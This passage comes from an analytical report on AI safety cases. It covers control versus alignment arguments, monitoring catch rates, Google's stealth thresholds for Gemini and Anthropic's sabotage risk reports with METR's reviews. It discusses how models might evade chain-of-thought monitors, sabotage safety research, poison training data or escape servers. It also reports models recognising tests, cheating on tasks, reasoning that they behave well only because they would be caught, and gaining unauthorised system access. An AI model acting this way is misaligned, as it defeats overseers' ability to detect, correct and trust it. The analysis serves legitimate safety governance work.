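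Balesni and colleagues leave false alarms out of their calculation because, they argue, the safety case does not concern how much useful work the company gets from the agent. This omission overstates how well the safeguards work. In their calculation, reviewers recognise 99.5 per cent of flagged attacks, but people who expect every alert to be false are unlikely to sustain that rate. The first version of the safeguards sends the most suspicious 0.5 per cent of outputs to reviewers, which would mean 5,000 reviews a day at a million outputs a day. False alarms affect safety by reducing reviewers' attention and lengthening the queue, so a developer should measure detection and response at the workload its staff will actually have.

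Balesni and colleagues recognise that reviewers become less vigilant over long periods without an incident. They suggest regular simulated attacks to keep reviewers alert and check whether the safeguards have deteriorated. A few planted cases a week would add almost nothing to a queue of 1,000 a day, and would give the company a running estimate of its reviewers' catch rate and response time. Real attacks that happen once a month or never could not provide that estimate.

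### How much risk is acceptable, and for how long?

Clymer and colleagues recommend setting lower acceptable probabilities for worse outcomes, as aviation regulators do. The International Civil Aviation Organization rates risks on five levels of severity and five of likelihood, and a potentially catastrophic hazard must be much less likely than a minor one. A single limit for "harm" would not suit a system whose failures could range from misdirecting a payment to helping poison every later model.

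Someone should also challenge the developer's estimate of the remaining risk. Clymer and colleagues propose that regulators read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case, putting the AI system "on trial". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects that authorities such as the UK's Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. The disagreement is mostly about whether to use a risk case, since a red team with the right incentives and an independent judge would provide much of the same criticism.

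Approval of a safety case should expire. Clymer and colleagues limit it to a "deployment window", a set period after which the developer needs a new assessment, and they want auditors to revoke approval earlier if evidence undermines the case. Balesni and colleagues let the red team keep proposing attacks after deployment, and the judge can pause or restrict the system while the teams test a serious proposal.

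These rules work best if the developer writes down the conditions in advance and makes them measurable. The invented company could agree that its case lapses in any of these events:

- monitoring covers less than 90 per cent of agent activity in any week
- the response to a simulated attack takes longer than the fastest harm in the case
- the company changes the model behind the agent or the monitor
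- the queue of unreviewed alerts exceeds what the reviewers can read in a day

Under the first of these conditions, the company's case could become invalid if agents launched software with monitoring off, even if they did no damage. Without a list of such conditions, managers under pressure to keep the system running would have to decide whether the case still held. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* recalls that safety engineers use the term "shelf-ware" for a case that nobody consults after approval.

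### Is "it cannot evade this monitor" already a control claim?

A developer might hope for something between full inability and full control, namely the claim that its model cannot evade the monitor actually in use. In 2025 Google DeepMind sketched a second safety case along these lines, for models that have become too capable for the inability case. An automated monitor would read the models' chain of thought. DeepMind's argument has three steps:

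1. To achieve a difficult harmful goal without getting caught, a model has to work out its plan in writing.
2. A reader of that writing could tell that the model was doing something bad.
3. An automated monitor can do this reading on a large scale, about as well as a person.

Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, defend the claim that models need to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks. They accept that a model's written reasoning is often a poor guide to how it reached an answer, but say that this tends to happen on easy tasks, which the model could do without writing anything down. They add that the need for writing on hard tasks establishes only that the relevant information is somewhere in the text. Whether a reader can understand it depends on models continuing to reason in ordinary language.

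They also describe using DeepMind's stealth and situational awareness tests to assess what a model can do without monitoring, and whether it can evade monitors when a task requires difficult reasoning.

The monitors in the published stealth tests could not see the models' reasoning, so a model that failed those tests is even less likely to get past a monitor that can. A model that passed may or may not get past such a monitor, so a control argument requires a new test of that model against the monitor the developer actually uses.

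The intermediate claim is arguably a claim of inability, because it concerns what the model can do by itself. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that models got past such monitors only with substantial help from its testers, and judged that they were unlikely to do so unaided. In a control test, a red team would count an attack that succeeded with its help as a defeat for the safeguards, but DeepMind can discount the same success because it claims that the model would not find the method alone. Shah and Farquhar also say the company would probably rely next on AI control if models' reasoning became unreadable, which suggests that they regard control as a separate approach.

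The claim is nevertheless best understood as a control claim with a lenient assumption about the attacker, because it depends on a safeguard. If the company switched the monitor off, the model's abilities would be the same, but the company would have no reason left to think the model safe. The standard control argument in Clymer and colleagues' account includes the same claim, that the AI system cannot evade the control measures to cause unacceptable outcomes.

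That assumption is reasonable while models are poor at planning. It becomes less reasonable if a deployed model can find a usable plan in the documents it reads, just as a configuration guide can give a model awareness it lacked in testing. A developer that relies on the assumption should say what the model can access.

The classification also affects how much the developer has to prove. "It cannot evade the monitor" covers only detection among the eight claims in the table. Such a model can still cause harm if the monitor is off, if a reviewer dismisses the alert, or if the model is stopped two hours late. Calling the claim an inability argument would make it easy to overlook these gaps.

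### What an alignment argument can add

The risk from scheming is the chance that a model schemes multiplied by the chance that a scheming model gets past the safeguards, and evidence about alignment can lower the estimate of the first. If the acceptable risk is again 0.1 per cent, and the company immediately shuts down any agent it catches scheming, a scheming agent gets about one attempt. The chance of scheming would then have to be below about 13 per cent with the 0.75 per cent success rate from Balesni and colleagues' example, and below 0.6 per cent with the invented company's 16 per cent rate.

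Claiming that a model has less than a 13 per cent chance of scheming is far more modest than claiming that it is safe to run without safeguards, so even weak evidence about alignment is useful when control is good. If control is poor, the developer has to rely on the kind of alignment argument that Balesni and colleagues thought nobody could yet make.

They describe two ways to gather such evidence. A developer could study which features of training tend to produce scheming and show that its own training lacked them. Or it could use honeypots, which are staged situations that give a misaligned model a tempting chance to misbehave. In their fictional example, the agent behaves safely in 999 of 1,000 honeypots, and the developer says the rate of misbehaviour is "at most 0.1%".

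This overstates the evidence. One failure in 1,000 is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 0.5 per cent. The failure rate per honeypot is also different from the chance that the model is a schemer. Balesni and colleagues mention the possibility of a model that acts on only one good opportunity in 10,000. Such a model would have a 90 per cent chance of passing all 1,000 honeypots, but would act on about 100 of a million real opportunities. A model might also pass because it recognised the honeypots, or because the reward was not worth the risk of getting caught.

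Evidence about alignment can cover places that control does not reach. A well-intentioned agent is safe even when its monitor is off, and gaps in coverage were the largest source of risk at the invented company. Such evidence is most valuable when it would fail for different reasons than the safeguards. In Balesni and colleagues' example, the developer uses probes of the model's internal activity both to catch attacks in deployment and to check that the model is not faking good behaviour in the honeypots. If a scheming model's internal activity differed from what the developer expected, both sets of probes could miss it, and multiplying their probabilities of failure would understate the risk.

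## What did Google do when it could no longer rule stealth out?

In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), Google wrote that it could not rule out that its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, was approaching the company's threshold for stealth and situational awareness without mitigations. Google released the model with extra monitoring and new evidence about how it behaves. For earlier Gemini models, the company had relied on their inability to scheme successfully.

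Google's Frontier Safety Framework determines what the company must do after such a finding. Six months earlier, Google had given the stealth threshold a lower rank.

### From a critical level to a tracked one

Google first published the framework in May 2024 and updated it in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. The two 2025 versions (2.0 and 3.0) treated misalignment as an exploratory area with two critical capability levels, called instrumental reasoning levels 1 and 2. The April 2026 version (3.1) replaced both levels with a single Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL.

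| Threshold | Oversight it refers to | When a model reaches it | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (2025) | "Basic oversight mechanisms" | Google cannot rule out that, without additional mitigations, the model would significantly undermine human control | Critical |
| Level 2 (2025) | Monitoring of relevant outputs, including scratchpads | Google cannot detect or rule out the risk of the same outcome, even with this monitoring | Critical |
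| TCL (2026) | "Basic oversight mechanisms" | Same as level 1 | Tracked |

The TCL repeats level 1 almost word for word. Under the 2025 definition, a model with situational awareness could "work out" the relevant details of its deployment setting. The 2026 definition replaces "work out" with "discover", and a model that met the old definition would also meet the new one.

Google changed only the capability's rank, from a critical level to a tracked capability level (TCL). Critical levels concern severe harm, while TCLs are for significant risks that appear at lower levels of capability. Google therefore treated the same ability to undermine human control as a possible source of severe harm in September 2025 and as a lesser concern in April 2026.

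The old level 2 did depend on what a model could do despite monitoring of its reasoning. The definition gave the scratchpad, where a model writes out its reasoning, as one example of the monitored outputs. Level 2 also depended on what Google could "detect or rule out", so a model could reach it by becoming stealthier, or without changing at all if Google's monitors got worse. In effect, level 2 marked the point where a control argument based on reading the model's reasoning would fail.

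Version 3.1 has no equivalent. Its upper tier for misalignment consists of two critical levels for machine learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. A model could learn to hide its plans from a monitor that reads its reasoning without reaching either level, though Google would have to consider this when assessing the remaining risk.

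Google had some grounds for the change. In November 2025 Google DeepMind already described the research levels as its more mature way of managing misalignment risk. Phuong and colleagues also treat stealth as necessary but not sufficient for severe harm, so a threshold for stealth alone arguably belongs in a lower tier. But some routes to severe harm need no skill at AI research. A single faulty update caused the CrowdStrike failure, and a model able to cause something similar on purpose might be far from automating a research team.

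Although the TCL is a lower rank, it has explicit criteria for accepting the risk. The 2025 levels had none, so the framework did not specify what would make a model at level 1 safe enough to release.

The word "basic" makes the reference overseer a weak one, which suits an early warning. But the definition doesn't list which checks count as basic. Two assessors who agree about everything a model did in a test could still disagree about whether it had reached the TCL, because one regards automated code review as basic and the other doesn't.

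### What reaching the TCL triggers

Google commits to periodically assessing the residual risk from misalignment once a model reaches the TCL. The assessments may consider the model's capabilities, its propensities and Google's defences. They must also cover high-risk uses inside Google, because a misaligned model can do harm before any customer can use it. If Google finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it must add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's chain of thought.

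Google can accept the risk if it judges either that its safeguards have reduced the risk of significant harm to an acceptable level or that the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that such harm would require. The first judgment corresponds to a control argument and the second to an alignment argument, and the framework requires only one. An assessor who relies on propensity alone needs much stronger evidence about the model than one who can also point to good safeguards.

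The rules are stricter at the critical levels for AI research:

| | Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL | Critical levels for AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in question | Significant | Severe |
| Assessment of residual risk | Required | Required |
| Safety case | Not required | Required |
| Can evidence about propensity be enough by itself? | Yes | No, it is one consideration among several |
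| Security of the model's weights | A level that Google judges adequate | Recommended level 3 or 4, on a scale based on one from the research organisation RAND |

Google can also depart from the recommended security levels if it judges other protection adequate.

So a model can be stealthy enough to concern Google without the company having to write a safety case. A residual risk assessment may contain the same evidence, but unlike DeepMind's inability case, it doesn't have to lay out each claim for reviewers to challenge.

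The acceleration level may also come too late to help much with stealth. A model reaches it only when it "has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially. If that model had been sabotaging safety research, the requirement for a safety case would take effect after much of the damage was done. Google can act earlier, because it sets alert thresholds below its critical levels and may apply safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. The automation level is better here because it depends on what a model can do, not on what it has already done.

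Timing is also a problem for internal use. Google commits to assessing a new model's critical capabilities before its first external release. High-risk internal use of a model at the TCL requires prior approval, but Google may not know a model is at the TCL until it has done that assessment. Under the framework, risk management runs throughout development "as appropriate", which allows earlier tests but doesn't set a date for them.

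Further development needs no such approval at the TCL. Google may keep training the model without showing that its safeguards are good enough, although an OpenAI model reached the live internet during training in September 2026. In practice, Google does more than its rules require here by hardening its training environments and scanning them for weaknesses.

For misuse, Google may consider what other companies' models can already do. If a rival's model gives the same dangerous help with fewer safeguards, Google's release adds little risk. Google rightly leaves this factor out of its criteria for deployment safeguards against misalignment, because a scheming model at another company does not make one inside Google any less dangerous.

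### The verdicts on Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3 and Argon

Gemini 2.5 Pro passed two of the five stealth tests and two of the eleven awareness tests, well below the limits in DeepMind's inability case. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro solved one of four stealth tests and three of eleven awareness tests. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither level 1 nor level 2. The new model did not consistently improve on Gemini 2.5 Pro and in many cases scored lower.

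Google DeepMind ran these tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. It expected the final version to perform similarly because other tests had shown no material change in capability. This shortcut is reasonable when a model is far below the threshold, but it would be risky near the threshold because a small gain in stealth might not show up in tests of general capability.

Google DeepMind ruled out level 2 without testing for it separately. It reasoned that level 2 was strictly higher than level 1, so a model below level 1 must also be below level 2. This is sound if the monitoring is added on top of the basic checks, since a model that cannot get past the basic checks alone will not do better against both. Once Google could no longer rule out level 1, the argument no longer applied. To rule out level 2, it would have had to test a model against a monitor that reads reasoning, and the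 published stealth tests do not include one.

Outside testers also examined whether Gemini 3 Pro could sabotage AI research. They found it better at this than earlier Gemini models but not consistently successful at complex, multi-step sabotage. They thought it unlikely that the model could cause a catastrophe by itself through such sabotage during internal use, and Google DeepMind's experts agreed.

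Google DeepMind also used the inability argument to discount the outside testers' finding that Gemini 3 Pro was prone to strategic deception in some circumstances. It accepted that this tendency might affect users, but could tolerate it because of the good result on what the model was able to do.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, weakened one side of that argument by consistently solving three awareness tests that no earlier model had. With Argon, Google could no longer rely on the argument as a whole. Google says it cannot rule out that Argon, without mitigations, is approaching the TCL, which it describes as indicating "the potential for undermining or evading human oversight without additional mitigations". It gives no test scores in that passage, but says there that Argon may also be approaching two critical levels for misuse, one for cyberattacks and one for biological threats.

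Google cannot rule out that Argon is close to a threshold, the level at which Google could not rule out that the model would undermine human control. This is weaker than a finding that Argon can evade Google's oversight, which Google has not made. An outsider can't tell from this wording whether Argon is just below the threshold or Google's tests are too imprecise to place it.

Read literally, the framework's duties at the TCL begin when a model has reached it, and Google says only that Argon may be approaching it. For critical levels, Google was already acting before that point in 2025, when it applied safeguards to any model that it could not rule out being at one. With Argon it assessed the risk and added safeguards even earlier, when the model might only have been near the TCL. Google deserves credit for this, but its vague wording also lets it avoid saying whether the TCL's duties apply.

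Google would now find it harder to return to an inability argument, whatever Argon's scores. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a detailed commentary on the safety report, the blogger thezvi writes that the model recognises tests much more often than its predecessors. Low scores from such a model are poor evidence of what it cannot do, although it is unclear how much recognising tests affects Argon's results, and thezvi sees evidence in both directions.

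### What Google relies on for Argon

The Argon report has 217 pages, many more than earlier Gemini safety reports, and its section on loss of control includes these four parts:

| Part of the report | Question it addresses |
|---|---|
| Assessments against the critical and tracked levels | How capable is the model? |
| Holistic assessment of AI research risks | How much is AI speeding up Google's own research? |
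| Holistic assessment of loss-of-control risks | How likely is serious harm, given the model and the safeguards? |
| Alignment assessment | How does the model tend to behave? |

The last three entries in the table are new for Google. "Holistic" here means that assessors weigh many kinds of evidence to reach an overall judgement, without applying a fixed rule to a score. DeepMind's inability case had a rule that anyone could check.

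thezvi thinks that holistic assessment works at a company with a strong safety culture that keeps to the spirit of its rules, and fails completely at one that only wants to look safe. He finds the decisions of the three leading companies reasonable so far, but complains that none of them will commit to anything. A fixed rule has drawbacks too. DeepMind's cut-offs were partly arbitrary, and a company can meet a rule while missing the danger it was written for. The advantage of a rule is that outsiders can see when a company breaks it.

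In its assessment of AI research, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration, but it did find that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved. If AI had substantially accelerated research, Argon would be at a critical level and its risk assessment would have to include a safety case. How much Google has to prove about stealth, and in what form, therefore depends on the pace of research, even though a model can be stealthy in a company whose research has not sped up.

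The assessment of loss-of-control risks opens with its main findings and scope, then goes into detail, and lists its key assumptions in a separate section of about three pages. Putting the assumptions in one place is good practice, and doing so in the inability case would have helped its external reviewers.

Google describes a safeguard platform that monitors its AI agents and responds to what it finds. Some monitors check the agents' actions and others read their chain of thought, and both can call in a dedicated response team. According to thezvi, Google considers chain-of-thought monitoring one of its most effective techniques. Google avoids training its models directly against the monitors, because they might learn to write harmless-looking reasoning instead of behaving better.

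Google presents these measures as a second line of defence, behind alignment. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues had expected developers to turn to control first and to alignment only later. Google's order makes sense as engineering, since a model that never tries to cause harm is safer than one that tries and is caught, but it is less convincing as evidence. A company can test a monitor by planting harmful acts and counting how many it catches, but has no comparable way to measure what a model would do when the stakes are real.

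### Is the model inclined to scheme?

The alignment assessment provides the evidence for accepting Argon based on its propensities. It covers, among other things, specification gaming (following a task's literal instructions while defeating its purpose), cheating and overreach. Google reports less overreach than before, meaning the model is less likely to continue with tasks it cannot do.

These results are useful for customers but are weak evidence about scheming. A model may cheat openly on a coding task without having a hidden aim, and one that does have a hidden aim has good reason not to cheat where anyone might notice. thezvi also accuses Google of comparing Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that the new model always wins. His clearest example is about flattery of users rather than stealth, but the same choice of comparison could make any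 propensity appear to be improving.

Honeypots, which tempt a model to misbehave, are more relevant to scheming, but good behaviour in them counts for less if the model expects to be caught. In one extract that thezvi quotes, Argon rejects a "compiler hijack" in its written reasoning because researchers would then make Argon a famous example of a deceptive AI. The model behaved well, but its stated reason was that people would find out, a reason that would not apply where it expected nobody to look.

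One extract can't show how Argon usually reasons, and Argon may also have better reasons for behaving well than the risk of being caught. Still, the extract raises the possibility that its good behavior depends on being monitored, which an alignment argument has to rule out. To accept Argon on its propensities alone, Google would need evidence that the model behaves just as well when it believes nobody is checking.

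Here Argon's two lines of defence could support each other. If the model behaves well only because it expects to be caught, effective monitoring will keep it behaving well, but the alignment results will hold only as long as the monitoring does. The two defences are then not independent, so an assessor who multiplied a low chance of scheming by a low chance of evading the monitors would overstate the system's safety, because weaker monitoring would raise both chances.

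### How close does this come to a control argument?

A control argument needs the eight claims set out earlier, from scope to expiry. Google's framework requires some of them at the TCL and leaves others to the company's judgement.

| Claim | What the framework asks for at the TCL |
|---|---|
| Scope | Approval of external and high-risk internal deployments |
| Match | No explicit requirement that the tested safeguards be the ones in use |
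| Effort | Tests such as red teaming, with no standard for how good the red team must be |
| Detection | Evidence that safeguards are effective, with no minimum catch rate |
| Response | "Monitoring and escalation" as one possible safeguard, with no time limit |
| Independence | Consideration of whether safeguards could be circumvented or switched off, but not of whether they would fail together |
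| Residual risk | An "acceptable level", with no figure |
| Expiry | Periodic reassessment, with no list of events that end an approval |

Google has reasons for leaving its framework flexible. It calls the science of AI risk assessment immature and says its judgements will often be partly subjective. A minimum catch rate set in April 2026 might have been wrong for Argon by October. But Google could leave the numbers out of the framework and still publish them for each model, as it did with Gemini 3 Pro's scores.

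For Argon, Google bases its argument on scope and detection. It states the scope of its loss-of-control risk assessment, and its monitors check both actions and reasoning, so an agent that hides its intentions in one may still reveal them in the other. Google also has a response team, which addresses the weakness that OpenAI's September incident exposed. The team makes a timely response possible, but to show that the response is timely, Google would have to report how long the team takes to stop an agent.

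Outsiders cannot easily check how well this works. thezvi notes that the report's chapter on mitigations is vague because Google treats the details as trade secrets. Some secrecy is justified, since precise details about the monitors could help an attacker, and future models may read them in their training data. But Google could publish three numbers without revealing much about how the monitors work: the share of agent activity they cover, the share of planted attacks they catch, and the typical time to stop an agent. Without these numbers, outsiders cannot repeat for Argon the calculation that showed 16 per cent of harmful acts getting through at the invented company.

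By using reasoning monitors, Google assumes that the model's written reasoning will reveal a harmful plan. Google DeepMind tested part of this assumption and found that 99.98 per cent of Gemini 3 Pro transcripts appeared comprehensible and 99.85 per cent appeared informative about the model's output. These were ordinary transcripts, so the figures show only that a monitor could usually follow the model's reasoning when the model had no reason to disguise it.

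The evidence is less reassuring for a model that has a reason to evade monitoring. thezvi reports that Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but that the model can often defeat monitoring of it when motivated to, though it then performs worse on hard tasks. That drop in performance supports DeepMind's argument that a model has to write out its plans to do something difficult. It doesn't protect against harm that is easy for the model to cause, so Google depends on its action monitors for those acts.

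Under the 2025 rules, this finding would have raised the question of whether Argon had reached level 2, which depended on whether Google could detect or rule out the danger even with a monitor reading the model's scratchpad. Google might well have answered that it could, because the model still reveals its reasoning on hard tasks and other monitors watch its actions. But it would have had to answer under a named threshold, and version 3.1 has no such threshold for this question.

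A similar ability had gone unnoticed in an earlier model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its written reasoning than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for it did not yet exist. Google therefore assessed the model without a measurement that now looks important to any control argument based on reading its reasoning. Periodic reassessment is the right remedy, provided that Google adds new tests rather than only repeating the old ones.

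After a model's first release, Google commits to reassessing critical capabilities only if a new version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and the gain could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. This works for an inability argument, which fails mainly when the model becomes more capable. A control argument can also fail when the model stays the same, for instance if a team switches off a monitor or the queue of alerts grows too long. The periodic reviews at the TCL could catch such changes, but because they follow a calendar, a monitor that fails the day after one review could go unnoticed until the next.

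Google's "appropriate governance function", which is part of the company, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Balesni and colleagues had suggested bringing in outsiders to offset commercial pressure. Google may involve outside experts and governments, but at the TCL its framework doesn't require an outsider to agree before release.

Google could still write a safety case for Argon voluntarily, starting from the monitoring platform and the assumptions it has already listed.

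## How do Anthropic's risk reports combine inability, alignment and monitoring?

Anthropic has published cases of this kind since its 2025 pilot report, which it described as roughly the "affirmative case" that its policy would require for more capable models. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026 covers Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. By that time Anthropic could no longer easily show what its models were unable to do. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of its automated tests of AI research ability, and the company described a "gray zone where clean rule-out is difficult". It decided to argue for the model's safety directly instead of relying on subjective judgements of capability.

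Anthropic defines sabotage as a model using its access to an organisation's systems, on its own initiative, to tamper with those systems or with decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The report does not cover deliberate misuse by people. Anthropic concludes that the risk from Opus 4.6 is "very low but not negligible".

### Four claims and eight pathways

Anthropic's main worry is a model with coherent misaligned goals, which it would pursue across many ordinary situations while trying to keep them hidden. The company makes four claims:

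1. Its current training methods are relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals of this kind.
2. Its alignment assessment found no evidence of them in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding them from that assessment.
4. Opus 4.6 is too limited at silent reasoning and long-term planning to do ambitious harm easily while the safeguards are in place.

Claims 1 and 2 are about alignment, while claims 3 and 4 are about inability. Claim 3 makes the model's good behaviour in tests believable, and claim 4 makes fairly modest safeguards sufficient. If Opus 4.6 were much better at acting covertly than Anthropic thinks, both the alignment evidence and the monitoring would be less reliable.

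Anthropic accepts that it has a weaker case against context-dependent misalignment, in which a dangerous aim appears only in some narrow set of circumstances. It relies more on safeguards there. It then rates how much each factor reduces the risk on eight pathways to catastrophe:

| Pathway | Misaligned acts needed | Lack of propensity | Monitoring and related safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose, a little at a time | Many, simple | Strong | Weak |
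| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Hidden weaknesses in code, for later models to use | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoned training data for later models | Moderate number and complexity | Strong | Moderate |
| Escape from Anthropic's servers | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Long-running unmonitored copy inside Anthropic | Moderate number, complex | Moderate | Weak |
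| Research sabotage at other AI developers | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Skewed decisions in major governments | Many, moderately complex | Strong | Weak |

Monitoring never gets a "strong" rating or a higher rating than lack of propensity. The February report therefore relies mainly on alignment, with monitoring as support. The table has no column for inability because Anthropic lists a capability limit only where it directly blocks a pathway. More often, such limits help indirectly by making lack of propensity and monitoring more reliable.

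### How good is the evidence?

Anthropic relies partly on SHADE-Arena, the test that pairs a main task with a hidden side task, to assess covert ability. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18 per cent of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning, and 16 per cent when it could not reason in writing. Anthropic infers that a model with this much skill and a real hidden goal would be "overwhelmingly likely to be caught".

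That conclusion is fair for a plan that needs many acts. If each act has an independent 18 per cent chance of success, three in a row succeed only 0.6 per cent of the time. But a plan that needs only one act would succeed almost one time in five. Anthropic says a score above 60 per cent would clearly be a reason for concern about its safeguards, but a model could become much more dangerous before reaching that level. At 40 per cent, three acts in a row would succeed 6.4 per cent of the time, about eleven times as often as at 18 per cent. Anthropic concedes that it did not fine-tune the model for the test and that the test has no human baseline.

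The evidence about silent reasoning is more direct. Without writing anything down, Opus 4.6 could solve only about half of the maths problems that take people roughly three minutes. A complicated plan for sabotage should therefore leave traces in the model's written reasoning, although a simple decision to do a task badly might not.

As evidence of alignment, Anthropic cites the good record of earlier Claude models, simulated scenarios, monitoring of early use, and several person-weeks of work on the model's internal activity. It also had an earlier Claude model score every training environment for incentives to seek power, and none of the environments it successfully scored got more than 18 out of 100.

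Anthropic checked some of its auditing methods on models it had deliberately made to misbehave. In one exercise, an automated auditor found the planted behaviour in seven of ten cases. One of the three it missed was a model that passively held back on research, which is close to the first pathway in the table. For that pathway, Anthropic rates lack of propensity as strong and monitoring as weak, so it relies most heavily on its alignment assessment for a behaviour that one of its tools has missed. The exercise used a much older model, and Anthropic has since improved its methods.

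The main automated monitor is a supervisor model for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It checks at least a tenth of the code edits and commands that Claude Code produces for more than 90 per cent of staff. Each check covers the whole session up to that point, which helps with long sessions because they are more likely to be checked at least once. If Anthropic samples a tenth of actions independently, the chance of at least one check is 41 per cent for a session of five actions and 88 per cent for a session of 20.

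The supervisor caught 91 per cent of 187 synthetic sabotage attempts, and 98 and 100 per cent in two smaller sets. In real use it raises about 10,000 flags a week. A second model filters out common false alarms and summarises the rest, and a researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic tested the supervisor but not the filter or the whole process, so the 91 per cent is the detection rate for the supervisor alone. Anthropic has no comparable monitoring for sabotage in its customers' use of the model.

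### Sabotaging a few important experiments

Targeted sabotage of safety research shows how inability, alignment and monitoring combine. On this pathway, Opus 4.6 would tamper with a few experiments or plant damaging bugs, leading Anthropic's researchers to the wrong conclusion. They might then trust a safeguard that does not work, which a later model could exploit.

Anthropic begins by noting that its researchers already expect bugs and misleading results, so they try not to rely too heavily on one experiment, and they check a finding in more ways as they come to depend on it. To carry out the plan, the model would therefore have to find very important experiments where nobody is likely to notice tampering, then do as much damage as possible with each.

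On propensity (whether the model would try), Anthropic considers it very unlikely that Opus 4.6 has consistent goals that would lead it to attempt sabotage. It finds an occasional attempt plausible if something unusual in the context causes the model to depart from its normal role, but thinks such attempts are unlikely to coincide with the best opportunities for sabotage.

An attempt would then have to get past the researcher using the model, the supervisor, and the review of code before it enters a shared codebase. Anthropic expects these checks to work less well when the model suggests hypotheses or interprets results. It argues that catching even a low percentage of attempts would probably be enough, because discovering one would lead to a search for the others, and researchers could reverse most of the harm if they found it reasonably quickly.

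This last step works better against frequent sabotage than against the rare sabotage on this pathway. If each attempt independently has a 10 per cent chance of being caught, the checks have a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one of 30 attempts but only a 27 per cent chance of catching at least one of three. With only three attempts, the case depends on the claim that three acts of sabotage could not lead the research far astray. That seems plausible for a large research programme with many overlapping experiments, but neither the alignment assessment nor the monitor tests provide evidence for it, because it is a claim about how Anthropic does research.

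### What METR accepted and what it doubted

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) followed in March. METR could read the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. It also saw a draft review by Anthropic's stress-testing team and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic could redact or veto METR's review. METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how the model's training had changed, without affecting the review's main conclusions.

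METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It also agreed with Anthropic's verdict on five of the eight pathways, including targeted sabotage, and "mostly" agreed on the other three: gradual bad work on safety research, poisoned training data and government decisions. For these three, Anthropic rates lack of propensity as strong, higher than for the other five. METR objected that Anthropic's case for them relies on an alignment assessment that was not sensitive enough.

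Of the four main claims, METR was "uncertain" only about claim 3, that the model could not hide misaligned goals from the assessment. METR agreed with claim 2, that the assessment found no evidence of such goals, but this finding is much less reassuring if the model might have been able to hide them.

Several pieces of evidence seemed weak to METR:

- Anthropic had not studied in depth how often the model recognised artificial scenarios, or how this changed its behaviour.
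- Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10 per cent of runs on one set of METR's software tasks, which suggested that the assessment might have missed other bad behaviour.
- The tests of disguised reasoning did not use strong elicitation such as fine-tuning.
- The main evidence limiting the model's general capabilities was a survey of 16 Anthropic employees.

Anthropic reported that none of the 16 respondents thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five had originally said this was likely or already possible, but they changed their answers after the company followed up with them. METR was concerned that the follow-up might have pressured them.

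METR asked Anthropic to measure the effects of models recognising tests, to replace the survey with tests that could set an upper limit on capability, and to fine-tune models to find out how well they can disguise their reasoning. It also recommended attacking Anthropic's own review processes and extending the supervisor's coverage from 10 to nearly 100 per cent. Anthropic revised its report while METR was reviewing it, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones from the second version of its review.

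### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models. Three days later, the company corrected its account of the monitoring tests to say that its red team had attacked one key component of the system, not the whole system. In June, Anthropic still rated the alignment risk from Claude Mythos 5 as very low.

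In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). On 30 July, the company had disclosed that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

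Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the latest in the series, organises the argument differently. Its first claim is now that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Three claims about misalignment follow, then two about whether safeguards would prevent the harm. The last two claims are that the threat modelling is sufficient and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. Alignment still takes up the most space, with about 17 pages against nine for covert ability and ten for safeguards, plus an appendix on monitoring.

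Anthropic's claims about its safeguards vary with the threat. If the misalignment is known or appears only in certain contexts, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from most internal uses "likely to be mitigated". It considers mitigation only "somewhat likely" if the misalignment is severe, pervasive and unknown. A schemer would have this second kind of misalignment, and Anthropic relies mainly on its claim that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist. Google's rules for a model at its stealth threshold allow acceptance based on either safeguards or propensity, whereas Anthropic's conclusion needs both.

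METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight. The reviewers used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic again had a veto but made no redactions. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questions the methodology but affirms that the risk is low.

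In November, METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Do the parallel arguments fail together?

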